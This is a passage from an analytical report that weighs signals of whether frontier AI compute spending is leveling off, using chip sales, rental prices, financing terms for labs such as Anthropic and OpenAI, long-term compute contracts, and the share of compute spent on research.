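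The latest data are hard to interpret because Nvidia is again switching chip generations. The computing power of chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, with faint signs of a further slowdown. Epoch AI notes that Nvidia had not booked any sales of its next generation, Rubin, by the end of July. Rubin brought in nearly $20 billion the following quarter. If Epoch's next estimates include Rubin and still show growth slowing, a gap between generations will no longer be a good explanation.

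Nvidia's accounts also cover only part of the market. Epoch AI estimates that Broadcom shipped about 800,000 TPUs in the third quarter of 2026, 65 percent more than in the second. Their total computing power grew more, doubling to 2 million H100-equivalents, because the newer chips are faster. Nvidia's data center revenue grew 21 percent over roughly the same period. Broadcom forecast that its AI chip revenue would rise from $16.7 billion to $21.7 billion in its next quarter, according to Fierce Network's *Broadcom predicts AI chip revenue to double in 2027*. A fall in Nvidia's sales could therefore mean only that buyers had moved to TPUs. Kuo thinks uncertainty over who will run Nvidia is already helping Google sell its chips for use after 2028.

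### Delivery times, packaging and memory

Delivery times should shorten before revenue falls, since sellers work through old orders first. Dividing the backlog by the quarter's deliveries gives a rough estimate of delivery time. In the example above, this estimate falls from 2.4 quarters to less than one-fifth of a quarter within three months. Delivery times therefore react quickly, but duplicate orders distort them just as they distort the backlog. Public figures for AI chips come mainly from executives and analysts. Kress expects supply to fall short of demand at least through the end of fiscal 2028, Manufacturing Dive reports. Kuo says that orders for Nvidia chips mostly extend to between late 2027 and mid-2028, and those for TPUs to 2029.

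Kuo expects 8 to 9 million TPUs in 2027, 14 to 15 million in 2028 and 16 to 18 million in 2029, so growth would drop from about 70 percent in 2028 to 17 percent in 2029. That would count as a plateau in the number of chips, though perhaps not in dollars. Order books always look thinner for distant years because customers haven't finished ordering, so this is weak evidence of a plateau.

Packaging is booked further ahead than chips are. *Nvidia is bankrolling AI accelerator supply chain buildout to reserve production capacity* (Uko, 2026) describes deals worth billions of dollars with six suppliers of packaging, testing, optical parts and the bases that sit under chips, with the added supply due in 2027 and 2028. Three weeks later Nvidia announced more deals. Hardwareluxx puts the agreement with Amkor at almost $3 billion and says that Kinsus, which makes the bases, will increase its capacity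 for Nvidia more than 3.5-fold. Nvidia would be unlikely to sign such contracts in late 2026 if it expected sales to level off in 2027. However, it announces the deals it signs and would have no reason to publicize one that it let lapse, so the public would probably learn of cuts through leaks.

On November 20, Kuo reported that Google had cut its 2027 orders for the TPU 8i, a chip it makes with Broadcom, by about a million, or 20 percent. Google has not confirmed the cut. Broadcom's shares fell 10 percent that day, though other chip stocks were falling too. According to tradingcenter.it's *Google, Kuo segnala un taglio del 20% ai TPU Broadcom*, Google would use more of the 8t, a chip it develops with MediaTek. Google designed the 8t for large-scale training and the 8i for post-training and for serving customers, so if the report is right, Google may be moving money toward training. Three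 weeks before the report, Alphabet had said its capital spending would rise significantly in 2027.

Analysts' surveys of suppliers also differ too much to rely on any single one. In *博通大跌之际，这家投行放出“大卫星”*, 龙玥 compares forecasts of TPU shipments in 2028. Wolfe Research expected about 7 million, while a survey by the bank Mizuho pointed to more than 35 million, five times the figure in Mizuho's own model. A 20 percent change in one analyst's estimate is small next to that range, but it means more when the analyst used the same sources for both figures, as Kuo apparently did.

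Memory prices may be the best supplier signal because every AI chip needs high-bandwidth memory, whoever designs it. Kress said in August that prices had risen more than Nvidia expected and were "headed even higher into next year." Nvidia expects its gross margin to fall from 74.8 percent to between 71 and 72 percent this quarter, partly because it has not yet passed these costs on to customers. On revenue of $130 billion, that drop would reduce gross profit by about $4 billion.

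Memory prices are an imperfect guide to AI demand because phone and computer makers buy from the same three suppliers, so a weak year for phones could lower prices without any change in AI. Multiyear contracts also delay the effect of a drop in demand. The length of new contracts may be a better guide than the price. Nvidia signs for several years because it fears it won't get enough memory, and it would stop as soon as that fear passed. New supply commitments would then drop, probably before Nvidia's revenue fell.

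### Rental prices

Of these signals, rental prices are the most likely to reflect spare capacity first. A cloud company with idle chips can cut its hourly price the same day, and websites publish those prices daily, while suppliers' contracts change no more often than every few months. If a lab needed less computing than it had contracted for, it or its cloud partner could rent out the surplus, which would also push rental prices down.

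The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, which has money in AI companies, published the latest rental figures, from the data company Ornn, on October 23. Rents had risen since January by 160 percent for Nvidia's H200, 120 percent for the newer B200 and 35 percent for the H100, according to Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight*. *ИИ возвращает в строй старые видеокарты Nvidia* (2026), a report on the same data, gives 143 percent for the H200 and 54 percent for the H100, probably because it compares rents with what they would have been if the chips had lost value steadily over six years. Both show old chips becoming more expensive to rent, which points to a severe shortage. AI stocks were falling at the time, and companies that rent out chips were among the worst hit. Investors were worried about debt and returns, but nothing in the rental figures suggests that customers were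 using less.

Rental prices for the H100 and B200 fell to about 23 percent below their January level in the first quarter of 2026 and began to recover only in April and May. Over the same months, the hyperscalers were preparing to raise their spending forecasts, so anyone who treated a 20 percent fall in rents as a sign that spending was slowing would have been wrong within weeks.

Estimates of H100 rental prices also differ in level. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reports a median advertised rate of $3.53, 29 percent above the $2.74 in an index of actual transactions. The advertised figure is based on 36 listings. Sellers can offer discounts without changing their list prices, so transaction prices should fall first if demand weakens. The data may soon improve, since S&P Global Energy has begun to publish daily price assessments for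 four Nvidia models, with separate assessments for on-demand and interruptible rentals. Interruptible capacity, which providers sell cheaply and can take back, is likely to lose value first when chips sit idle.

Prices on long leases give some indication of where the market expects rents to go. Shanghai Metals Market's *H100 five-year closed-end price rises to 84,000, index still consolidates* reports that a Chinese provider quoted 84,000 yuan a month for a server on a five-year lease. One-year leases elsewhere in China cost 87,000. If rents fell as fast as Cottier and colleagues assume that chips lose value, about 28 percent a year, the average rent over five years would be some 40 percent below the first year's. The five-year discount is only 3 percent, which implies that providers expect rents to hold up for years, or that tenants will pay a great deal for certainty. This is one quote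 from a country where export controls restrict the supply of H100s, so it may be a poor guide to the American market. A widening discount on long American leases would be an early sign that providers expected a glut.

Chip rental prices track AI use more closely than AI training. Sevilla (2026) found in *Is a compute crunch coming?* that demand for tokens was growing much faster than the supply of chips to produce them. Epoch AI has since estimated that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, compared with 2.6-fold for computing power, yet rents still rose. Serving customers could keep rents high long after labs stop raising their training budgets. Labs also rent mostly on long contracts, so hourly prices reflect what smaller customers pay.

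A fall in rental prices would be better evidence of spare capacity in AI computing as a whole than of a plateau in training. The first-quarter dip suggests waiting until a fall has lasted more than one quarter and includes the newest chips, since older chips lose value whenever a new generation arrives in volume. Even with that delay, the warning would probably come before Nvidia's revenue fell, because Nvidia would still be delivering orders that customers have already placed into late 2027.

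## The terms on which AI labs raise money

Chip orders booked into 2027 will become running clusters only if the buyers can pay, and frontier labs pay largely with outside money. They sell shares, borrow, and sign long contracts to rent hardware that someone else buys. Nervous investors usually ask for more in return rather than refuse outright, so the sums raised can keep rising while the terms get tougher.

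In October 2026, JPMorgan and Goldman Sachs sold a $5 billion loan for Volta, a start-up that rents out AI chips, to equip a data center in Norway where Anthropic has signed up for capacity. According to The Business Times' *JPMorgan, Goldman boost yield on Volta AI loan to lure investors*, the banks first offered the loan at 97 to 98 cents on the dollar but sold it at 95 cents, with extra protections for lenders and an interest rate at the top of the planned range. The size of the loan didn't change, but the deeper discount cost Volta at least $100 million in cash.

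The amounts labs receive also lag behind lenders' current views, because much of the money that reaches a lab in a given year comes from agreements signed earlier. Those payments continue even if lenders have changed their minds, while each new deal is made at the current price.

### Five terms that can tighten

**Valuation** is the price investors put on the whole company, and it determines how much of the company a given sum buys. A lab that raises $80 billion gives up 4 percent of the company at a valuation of $2 trillion, and 5.3 percent at $1.5 trillion. Private valuations change only when a lab sells shares, so they can be months out of date.

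The interest spread is the extra interest a borrower pays above the rate on government bonds. Between loans, it can be tracked through credit default swaps (CDS), which insure lenders against default. Their yearly premium, stated as a percentage of the debt insured, moves with the spread. Comparing spreads rather than interest rates matters in 2026 because ten-year US government bonds themselves paid 5.19 percent in mid-October, according to ABC Money's *CoreWeave Credit Default Swaps Hit Record 1,038bp* (2026).

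Chips lose value quickly, which makes them poor collateral for lenders to seize if the payments stop. At the rate Cottier and colleagues assume, a chip is worth about 52 percent of its original price after two years. Worried lenders lend less against each chip, demand faster repayment, or ask for a claim on customer contracts as well.

AI labs receive some of their funding in stages, as milestones are met. Amazon has agreed to lend Anthropic up to $15 billion in steps of $5 billion, each of which depends on a target for computing capacity, according to Mint's *Why Anthropic could owe Amazon $110 b*. Broadcom will buy up to $42 billion of Anthropic's notes to help cover lease payments. UA.News' *Anthropic discloses $895.4 billion in data center commitments* reports that the notes pay 9 percent, or 13 percent if Anthropic misses revenue conditions. On the full $42 billion, the higher rate would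 add about $1.7 billion a year in interest. Terms like these can become stricter without a new negotiation, and a lab may receive less than the announced total.

In a supplier guarantee, a company that profits from the sale promises to cover part of the lenders' losses. These guarantees keep lending high even when lenders doubt the lab, so the interest rate on guaranteed debt is a poor measure of their confidence in it. The rate on unguaranteed debt is a better measure.

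### How the $34.5 billion TPU loan works

One deal contains both kinds of debt. In June 2026, the investment firm Apollo led a loan with Blackstone and several banks to buy more than a gigawatt of Google's TPUs for Anthropic. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) reconstructs the deal.

Anthropic first committed to lease the chips for five years. AI XPV Platform, a company that exists only for this deal, borrows the money, buys the racks and leases them to Anthropic, whose rent pays the interest and repays the debt. Lenders release the money in about 16 installments as the racks arrive, with around $24 billion to be released by summer 2027, so the debt never far exceeds the equipment that secures it. The Paypers' *Apollo and Blackstone close USD 35 bln Anthropic chip deal* reports that some investors declined because of this schedule, which can reduce their returns.

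The debt comes in three layers, called tranches:

| Tranche | Amount, $ billion | Interest | Broadcom's support | Repaid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 6 | 1 point above US government bonds | yes | first |
| A2 | 24 | 5.75% | yes | first |
| B | 4.5 | 8.5% | no | last |

If Anthropic defaults, Broadcom can take over the lease or arrange a sale of the racks. The proceeds go first to the A1 and A2 lenders, then to the B lenders. If the A1 and A2 lenders are still owed money, Broadcom covers up to $29 billion of it.

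If Anthropic stopped paying after two years, the special-purpose company would still owe about $19 billion on A1 and A2 and $2.9 billion on B, assuming level yearly payments at 6 percent interest and all three tranches paid down in proportion. If the racks had cost $34.5 billion and lost value at Cottier and colleagues' rate, they would be worth about $18 billion. Broadcom would cover the $1 billion shortfall on A1 and A2, and the B lenders would lose all they were still owed. In a rushed sale at half that value, Broadcom would pay about $10 billion. TPUs could well sell at a low price because, as an analyst at the ratings agency KBRA has pointed out, fewer customers can use them than can use Nvidia's chips.

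The gap between 8.5 and 5.75 percent is the best public measure of what Broadcom's promise is worth to lenders, because both tranches depend on the same rent and racks. Epoch treats the 2.75 points as an upper bound, since the A2 lenders are also repaid first. Lenders' lack of information also widened the gap. Semafor's *Anthropic resists sharing financial info with lenders, sources say* reports that some lenders passed on the B notes because they had not seen Anthropic's accounts in detail.

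Part of such a gap may be unrelated to default risk. In 2025 a company set up to build Meta's Hyperion data center paid 6.58 percent on its bonds, while comparable Meta bonds paid 5.5 percent, according to Mint's *Three AI megadeals are breaking new ground on Wall Street*. Meta had promised to cover those bondholders' losses if it walked away from the lease, so the extra point probably compensates them mostly for the deal's complicated structure.

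A wider gap on a later deal would mean that lenders charge more to bear Anthropic's risk without Broadcom's guarantee. They might doubt Anthropic's revenue, expect used TPUs to sell for less, or have more of the notes to absorb. It would not mean that Anthropic was about to buy fewer chips, because interest is a small part of the cost. The gap could also narrow because lenders came to doubt Broadcom, which would raise the guaranteed rate toward the other one. The cost of insuring Broadcom's debt rose 49 percent in the month to early November, according to UA.News' *CoreWeave bond yield exceeds 16%*.

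### Epoch's case that financing is not the limit

In August 2026 Epoch AI argued that financing was unlikely to be the immediate limit on the growth of frontier computing. Anthropic had announced a $50 billion building plan in November 2025, when its annualized revenue was less than $9 billion. Investors have since lent nearly all of that sum, much of it before revenue rose sharply. Epoch reasons that other labs won't need the cash up front, since Anthropic did not.

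The rest of the $50 billion is for buildings. Five project companies have borrowed $15.2 billion to build data centers for Fluidstack, a cloud company that will rent them and supply the capacity to Anthropic. Google promises to cover part of the lenders' losses if Fluidstack stops paying. The last column of the table below shows the debt divided by the power.

| Site | Developer | Power, megawatts | Debt, $ billion | Debt per megawatt, $ million |
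|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lake Mariner | TeraWulf | 378 | 3.2 | 8.5 |
| Barber Lake | Cipher | 207 | 1.7 | 8.4 |
| Abernathy | Fluidstack joint venture | 168 | 1.3 | 7.7 |
| River Bend | Hut 8 | 245 | 3.25 | 13.3 |
| Meridian Arc | Next Frontier and Fluidstack | 430 | 5.7 | 13.3 |

Lenders supplied far more per megawatt at the last two sites, so either those sites cost more to build or the developers put in less of their own money. Despite Google's support, Lake Mariner's debt carries 7.75 percent interest. Epoch attributes the high rate to the risk of construction delays and the limits on Google's promise.

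Epoch also expected later deals to become larger and cheaper as lenders gained experience. The next deal, in October, was larger but not cheaper. Banks and Blackstone agreed to provide $63 billion for about 1.5 gigawatts of TPUs. Mint's *Anthropic offers Blackstone double-digit yield in chip-financing deal* reports a rate of 10 percent on the notes that Broadcom doesn't guarantee, up from 8.5 percent four months earlier. Similarly rated borrowers typically pay about 7 percent in the public bond market. Only part of the increase reflects doubts about Anthropic, because there were also four times as many of these notes to sell, about $18 billion, and interest rates in general had been rising. The extra 1.5 points on $18 billion come to $270 million a year, compared with the roughly $25 billion a year that Anthropic's Broadcom leases will cost it.

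According to wallstreetONLINE's *Broadcom bürgt für Anthropic*, some banks considered pulling out of the deal until Broadcom's chief executive, Hock Tan, phoned them over a weekend, accepted higher rates and widened his company's guarantees. The banks plan to sell about $22 billion of the debt to bond investors but must wait until the chips arrive in late 2027, Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος's *Anthropic* (2026) reports. Because they have capped the interest that the borrower will pay, a rise in rates may force them to sell at a loss or keep the loans, which would leave less room for new ones.

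Broadcom's capacity to give guarantees is also limited. Apollo (2026) described the first deal as the start of a platform for more than 20 gigawatts through 2028. At the October price of $42 billion a gigawatt, 20 gigawatts would cost about $840 billion. If Broadcom supported about 69 percent of that, as it does in the October financing, it would be supporting about $580 billion, more than a third of its market value. Its exposure on each deal does shrink as the rent comes in. Moody's has warned that the risk to Broadcom will rise if it does several such deals in a short time, according to Khaleej Times' *Wall Street banks, Blackstone line up $63 billion* (2026).

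Epoch's near-term claim has held up, since the money for 2027 is in place. Epoch also expected financing to get cheaper, which has not happened, and the platform's plans for 2028 depend on guarantees that may not be enough.

### Credit markets in autumn 2026

The table shows the yearly cost of insuring each company's debt for five years, as a percentage of the amount insured. The latest figures come from *KI-Schulden* (2026), an overview on a German finance site. Oracle's 2025 figure comes from the Los Angeles Times article *Morgan Stanley warns Oracle its credit protection nearing record high* (2025).

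| | Autumn 2025 | Mid-October 2026 | Late November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoreWeave | about 3.9 | 10.4 | 13.1 |
| SoftBank | | 4.2 | 5.0 |
| Oracle | 1.25 | 2.9 | 3.6 |
| Alphabet | | | 0.9 |

A common rule turns such a premium into the chance of default within five years. It assumes that lenders would lose 60 percent of what they are owed:

chance of default ≈ 1 − e^(−5 × premium ÷ 0.6)

With premiums entered as decimals, this gives chances of 67 percent for CoreWeave, 26 percent for Oracle and 7 percent for Alphabet. The true chances are probably lower, because sellers of insurance also want to be paid for taking the risk, and these prices come from few trades.

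CoreWeave, which rents computing to Microsoft, OpenAI and others, is the company most likely to raise less money because of tighter terms. Demand for its computing is growing, and its revenue more than doubled in a year. But The Daily Upside's *Is CoreWeave’s Tapestry of Debt Unraveling?* says analysts expect it to spend about $50 billion a year from 2027. Borrowing that much at 17 percent, roughly what its bonds yielded in November, would add $8.5 billion a year in interest, compared with revenue of about $10 billion a year at its second-quarter rate. It will have to build less, find cheaper financing, or get help from a customer or supplier.

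Oracle's record is harder to interpret. The cost of insuring its debt reached a three-year high in November 2025, and analysts at Morgan Stanley thought this was probably largely because banks were buying insurance on their own construction loans to Oracle's sites. If so, the cost rose because lending rose, whereas a warning signal should rise before lending falls. Oracle kept spending, and eleven months later it announced that its capital spending would peak by spring 2028. That could be an early case of financing terms worsening before the amounts raised fall, or Oracle might have planned the peak all along.

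Large borrowers could still sell bonds. Goldman Sachs counted five AI-related bond issues worth $67 billion in just over a week after October 29. Bank of America expects AI-related borrowing to grow 31 percent in 2027, to $685 billion, and then fall 23 percent in 2028, returning it to near its 2026 level. The forecast covers only borrowing, and hyperscalers could replace some of that borrowing with profits.

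Lenders are also becoming choosier about which projects they back. James Martin, a credit strategist at the bank SMBC, said in KSL's *Private credit roundup* that investors favored data centers close to completion and wanted more compensation for the others. The projects furthest from completion would house the models of 2028 and later, so tighter credit should take a year or more to affect training budgets.

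### Valuations and Anthropic's listing

Shareholders offered better terms than lenders did. Bloomberg reported in September that OpenAI was in talks to raise at least $30 billion at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion, up from $852 billion in March. OpenAI is not expected to list its shares before 2027.

Anthropic published its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the filing that precedes a US listing, on October 26. Investors had discussed a valuation of $2 trillion early that month, but estimates fell as AI shares slid. The company set a price range of $70 to $78 a share on November 10. It later sold shares at $83, which valued it at about $1.5 trillion including employees' stock options, a quarter less than investors had discussed in early October.

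The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026) reports that Anthropic enlarged its offering from 825 million shares to 980 million. It raised $81.3 billion in the largest listing ever and another $26 billion in a private sale. Orders came to six or seven times the shares available, in a week when technology stocks were falling. On November 19, the first day of trading, the shares closed at $97.17, valuing the company at $1.75 trillion, according to The National's *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price after volatile Nasdaq debut* (2026). The main US indexes fell more than 2 percent that day.

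About a quarter of the new money came from the private sale to AMD, Broadcom, Alphabet, Microsoft, Nvidia and TSMC, which all sell to Anthropic or make chips for companies that do. These companies have reasons to invest that ordinary shareholders lack, so the public offering is better evidence of demand.

Anthropic had $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September, and the proceeds of both sales bring that to about $237 billion. Its purchases and leases due within twelve months total $69.8 billion, so it could cover more than three years at that rate without any revenue. Even if investors turned against the company in early 2027, it would have little reason to cut its training budget that year. The daily share price now shows outsiders changes in investors' confidence sooner than private rounds did, but any effect on spending would come much later.

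### Contracts that bind whether or not the lab uses them

Under a non-cancellable commitment, the buyer pays whether or not it uses the capacity. Anthropic has promised to spend at least $110 billion on Amazon's cloud by April 2036, and if it used only $90 billion, it would owe Amazon the other $20 billion. CNA's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout hinges largely on deals* gives the commitments in a confidential draft of the filing, from September:

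| Supplier | Amount, $ billion | Runs until | Way out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broadcom (chip leases) | 161.2 | five years | only after a default |
| Google | 111.1 | July 2033 | Anthropic pays any shortfall |
| Amazon | 110 | April 2036 | only if Amazon breaches |
| xAI | up to 84.5 | 2029 | mostly, with 90 days' notice |
| Microsoft | 31.4 | May 2033 | only if Microsoft breaches |
| AMD | over 20 | | |

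The amounts add up to $518 billion, the first total to become public. Without xAI and AMD, they come to $414 billion, the 80 percent that Anthropic described as non-cancellable or payable regardless of use. The $518 billion therefore includes a large contract that Anthropic can leave within three months.

Later totals include more commitments. An October draft put them at over $600 billion, with up to $150 billion more under negotiation, according to Freedom Bunker's *Anthropic’s Updated S-1* (2026), a hostile summary of a Wall Street Journal report. Outsiders calculated the figure of about $800 billion. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) added up the contracts, and Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026) gives a similar number. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* explains that MarketWatch's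 total, $807 billion, combines fixed obligations with spending that may never happen. Anthropic's own total was blacked out in the October filing, but the amended filing of November 2 gave $895.4 billion of purchases and leases.

Two changes explain much of the difference between $518 billion and $800 billion. The deal for xAI's computing, now with its parent SpaceX, grew to as much as $120.5 billion, and Anthropic reserved another $125–150 billion of capacity for 2028 to 2031, according to UA.News' *Anthropic commits to spend up to $567 billion on computing capacity*. Together these bring the total to about $680–705 billion. Data center leases, some running to 2045, probably account for much of the rest.

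Payments due soon are a better guide to whether spending is leveling off than the totals. The $69.8 billion due within a year is about three times Anthropic's compute bill at the second quarter's pace, though some of it may pay for equipment that lasts for years. The Business Times' *Anthropic mum on investment grade as it warns of more debt* (2026) reports that leases that had not yet begun grew from about $50 billion in December 2025 to $321 billion in June 2026. The value of those leases should stop growing well before the payments do.

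AI labs' spending commitments also appear in cloud companies' backlogs. Anthropic's $31.4 billion commitment to Microsoft would make up about 5 percent of Microsoft's $677 billion backlog. Google signs contracts with suppliers to serve Anthropic, and those suppliers book the orders too. Treating a lab's commitments, a cloud company's backlog and a chip designer's orders as three signs of demand may therefore count one decision three times. A backlog's value also depends on its customers being able to pay. CoreWeave's chief executive argues that its backlog, which Deutsche Bank puts above $100 billion, more than covers its debts, according to UA.News' *CoreWeave CDS spreads exceeded 1,000 bps*. But the backlog is future revenue, and CoreWeave must still pay for chips, buildings and power out of it.

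Contracts like these would delay a plateau and probably make it sharper. Suppose a lab owes its suppliers at least $70 billion in the first year, $110 billion in the second and $130 billion in each of the next three. At the end of the first year, it decides it needs only $70 billion of computing a year. Its spending would level off at once without the contracts, but with them its payments rise 57 percent in the second year and 18 percent in the third, so the 20 percent rule would date the plateau a year late. When the contracts end, spending can fall by almost half in one step.

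In the meantime, the lab would probably use some of the computing it has already paid for to train models and rent out the rest, so its training compute could keep growing even after it no longer wanted to spend more. It would first cut whatever it can cancel. For Anthropic that is the SpaceX deal, and a notice to end it would be an earlier sign of trouble than any change in the totals.

If a lab ran out of money, its payments would stop suddenly, and Broadcom, Google and the lenders without guarantees would share the losses.

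### OpenAI's changing plan through 2030

OpenAI hasn't published a comparable filing, so outsiders follow its plans through press reports of what it tells investors. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said in November 2025 that the company had commitments of about $1.4 trillion. In early 2026, reports put its planned compute spending through 2030 at about $600 billion, which looked like a cut of more than half. Later reports put it at about $750 billion and then $856 billion.

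The first two numbers cover different years. Altman was talking about eight years, which run to 2033. The other plans stop three years earlier and so leave out what would be the most expensive years. One way to compare them is to start each plan with the roughly $50 billion that OpenAI has committed for 2026 and ask what steady growth would produce the total:

| Plan | Total, $ billion | Years | Growth per year | Spending in 2030, $ billion |
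|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | 1,400 | 2026–2033 | 34% | 163 |
| Early 2026 | 600 | 2026–2030 | 45% | 221 |
| First increase | 750 | 2026–2030 | 57% | 304 |
| Second increase | 856 | 2026–2030 | 65% | 366 |

On these assumptions the original plan would have cost about $490 billion by 2030, less than the $600 billion that seemed to replace it, so the apparent cut may not have been a cut. The comparison is rough, since growth won't be steady and Altman's figure may include hardware that OpenAI's partners will own. But it is enough to show that the change in headline totals is not evidence of a plateau.

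The increases from $600 billion to $856 billion are more informative because the totals cover the same years. They suggest that OpenAI or its investors became more confident during 2026. OpenAI shares such plans while it is raising money, when it has reason to make its spending look both ambitious and affordable to investors. The totals also include the cost of serving customers.

Even the highest plan implies much slower growth than in 2026, when OpenAI's compute budget roughly tripled. But none of the plans implies a plateau, which under the 20 percent rule would require the total through 2030 to fall below about $370 billion.

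## Compute spending relative to revenue, and the share spent on research

A lab's contracts largely settle how much it will pay for computing, but the lab decides how much of that computing goes to research and how much to customers. Its research compute is the product of three factors:

research compute = revenue × (compute spending ÷ revenue) × research share of compute

The formula holds by definition, because revenue and compute spending cancel out, but it is useful because the three factors depend on different things and can move in opposite directions. A lab's research compute can grow because the lab earns more, spends more on computing per dollar earned, or shifts chips from serving customers to research. Research compute can level off while revenue is still climbing.

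### Where the figures come from

Revenue is the easiest factor to find. Anthropic, as a listed company, must now report it every quarter. The press reports OpenAI's revenue, usually as a run rate, which is recent revenue extrapolated to a full year. When a company is growing fast, its run rate is higher than the revenue in its accounts. Epoch AI put Anthropic's run rate at $30 billion after the first quarter of 2026, but the company's revenue in that quarter was about $4.7 billion, or $19 billion a year. Compute spending is 0.45 times the run rate and 0.72 times the annualized quarterly revenue.

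Compute spending covers research, training and serving customers. Labs that rent their chips record the spending as an expense when the capacity becomes available. Google and Meta don't publish how much of their computing their AI labs use, so outsiders can't work out the ratio of compute spending to revenue for those labs. The bills of OpenAI and Anthropic also leave out some computing, because cloud companies such as Microsoft and Amazon sell the labs' models through their own services and run them on their own chips. Epoch AI guesses that counting those chips would add about 25 percent to each lab's computing.

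The research share is the hardest factor to estimate because neither lab publishes it. In its filing, Anthropic describes its computing as "a single, shared resource across all workloads" and doesn't explain how it divides that resource. Tom's Hardware estimated the research share by starting with the total compute bill and subtracting the cost of serving paying customers and the most that free access to Claude could have cost. The remainder covers training, research and Anthropic's own use of Claude, and it is a minimum because the allowance for free access is a maximum.

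Some of that internal use is office work, but much of it is close to research. Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* (2026) reports that Claude wrote more than 90 percent of the contributions to the company's code in September.

### From 14-fold revenue growth to fivefold research growth

The table applies the formula to Anthropic's October 2026 filing. Dollar amounts are in billions.

| | First half of 2025 | First half of 2026 | Growth factor | Status |
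|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 1.16 | 16.29 | 14.0 | reported |
| Compute spending | 2.33 | 8.95 | 3.8 | reported |
| Compute spending ÷ revenue | 2.01 | 0.55 | 0.27 | from reported figures |
| Serving paying customers | 1.02 | 2.38 | 2.3 | reported |
| Free access to Claude, at most | 0.12 | 0.64 | 5.4 | outside estimate |
| Research and internal use, at least | 1.20 | 5.93 | 4.9 | outside estimate |
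| Research share of compute, at least | 52% | 66% | 1.29 | outside estimate |

Multiplying the growth factors of the three terms gives

14.0 × 0.27 × 1.29 ≈ 4.9

Anthropic's revenue grew 14-fold in a year, but its spending on computing per dollar of revenue fell to about a quarter of its earlier level. Research received a larger share of the computing budget, which offset a little of the fall in research computing per dollar of revenue.

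The fivefold growth doesn't depend much on the estimate for free access. If free access had cost nothing in either year, research and internal use would have risen from $1.31 billion to $6.57 billion, still a factor of 5. Even if free access had cost the maximum in one year and nothing in the other, the factor would stay between 4.5 and 5.5.

The filing also provides a check on an older outside estimate. Using figures leaked to the press in December 2025, Epoch AI estimated that Anthropic would spend $4.1 billion on research compute and $2.7 billion on serving customers that year, though it called the estimate somewhat speculative. Anthropic's accounts put compute spending at about $4.4 billion for the first nine months of 2025. To reach Epoch's total of $6.8 billion, Anthropic would have had to spend $2.4 billion in the fourth quarter, which is between the $2.1 billion it spent in the third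 quarter and the $3.4 billion it spent in the first quarter of 2026. The leaked figures seem to have been close, which is some reason to trust similar leaks about OpenAI.

The source of Anthropic's research funding also changed. In the first half of 2025, the company had 2 cents of each revenue dollar left after serving customers, partner fees and marketing, about $23 million in total, so investors paid for nearly all of its research compute. A year later it had 66 cents of each dollar left, about $10.8 billion, which is almost twice the estimated research bill. Staff pay and other costs exceeded the remainder, leaving an operating loss of about $0.7 billion for the half-year.

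### Two explanations for a falling ratio

A fall in compute spending from 2.01 to 0.55 times revenue could mean that budget growth is slowing, because the lab expects to gain less from more computing or because its owners want profits. It could also mean that revenue has grown faster than the supply of chips and the lab could afford to spend much more.

Timing explains much of the fall in Anthropic's compute spending relative to revenue. In its filing, Anthropic attributes the improvement partly to capacity it bought 12 to 18 months ahead, Tom's Hardware reports. It would have ordered capacity for the second quarter of 2026 between late 2024 and mid-2025, when its revenue was less than $3 billion a year. By the time that capacity was running, revenue had reached a rate of $46 billion a year. If revenue had reached only $15 billion a year, the same capacity would have cost about 1.5 times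 revenue, as it did in the third quarter of 2025. The ratio therefore depends heavily on how far the company underestimated demand more than a year earlier. Compute spending itself grew 3.8-fold, so it showed little sign of slowing.

The quarterly figures show a more recent turn. Some entries come from subtracting one period in the accounts from another.

| Quarter | Revenue, $ billion | Compute spending, $ billion | Compute spending ÷ revenue |
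|---|---|---|---|
| July–September 2025 | 1.4 | 2.1 | 1.5 |
| January–March 2026 | 4.7 | 3.4 | 0.72 |
| April–June 2026 | 11.6 | 5.6 | 0.48 |
| July–September 2026 | 17.0 | 9.9 | 0.58 |

Anthropic's revenue per dollar of compute spending fell from $2.08 in the second quarter to about $1.72 in the third, as compute spending rose 77 percent and revenue rose 47 percent. The ratio was still higher than a year earlier. Anthropic pointed to improving revenue per compute dollar in its November update, according to The Tribune's *Anthropic revenue surges 1,127% to USD 17 billion in Q3* (2026).

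About $5 billion of the third-quarter bill went to short-term capacity, which costs significantly more than capacity under multiyear contracts. If short-term chips cost 50% more, the premium came to about $1.7 billion, and without it the ratio would have been 0.48, the same as in the previous quarter. Higher prices may therefore explain the increase. But a company slowing its spending wouldn't pay a premium for more chips, and The Tribune reports that Anthropic expects to use more short-term compute in the near term.

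The evidence so far suggests there is room to spend more, and the next year will be a fairer test. Anthropic's compute bill for the twelve months to September 2026 was between $21 billion and $22 billion. Its commitments are almost all for compute and infrastructure, according to CNN Chile's *Anthropic suma ingresos por US$ 33.242 millones a septiembre* (2026), and $69.8 billion of them come due in the following twelve months. If that were all compute expense, the bill would more than triple. Fourfold annual growth would bring the bill to about $86 billion.

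| October 2026 to September 2027 | If budgets are slowing | If the lab has room to spend more |
|---|---|---|
| Compute bill | $70 billion or less | well above $70 billion |
| Short-term purchases | shrink as contracted chips arrive | keep growing |
| Research share of compute | falls from two-thirds | stays near two-thirds |
| Operating margin | widens | stays thin |

The table omits the ratio of compute spending to revenue because it would separate the two cases poorly. With revenue of $140 billion, the ratio would be 0.5 if compute spending were $70 billion and 0.6 if it were $86 billion. A 20 percent error in the revenue forecast would hide that difference. The dollar amount is a better indicator, although late deliveries could hold it down even if Anthropic wanted to spend more.

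The contracts also make a plateau in research compute unlikely next year. If Anthropic pays $70 billion for computing, its research share would have to drop from two-thirds to about a quarter for research compute to stay within 20 percent of this year's level. The company could make that change because it manages its chips as one pool and can move them between uses, but it would have to decide to put customers first.

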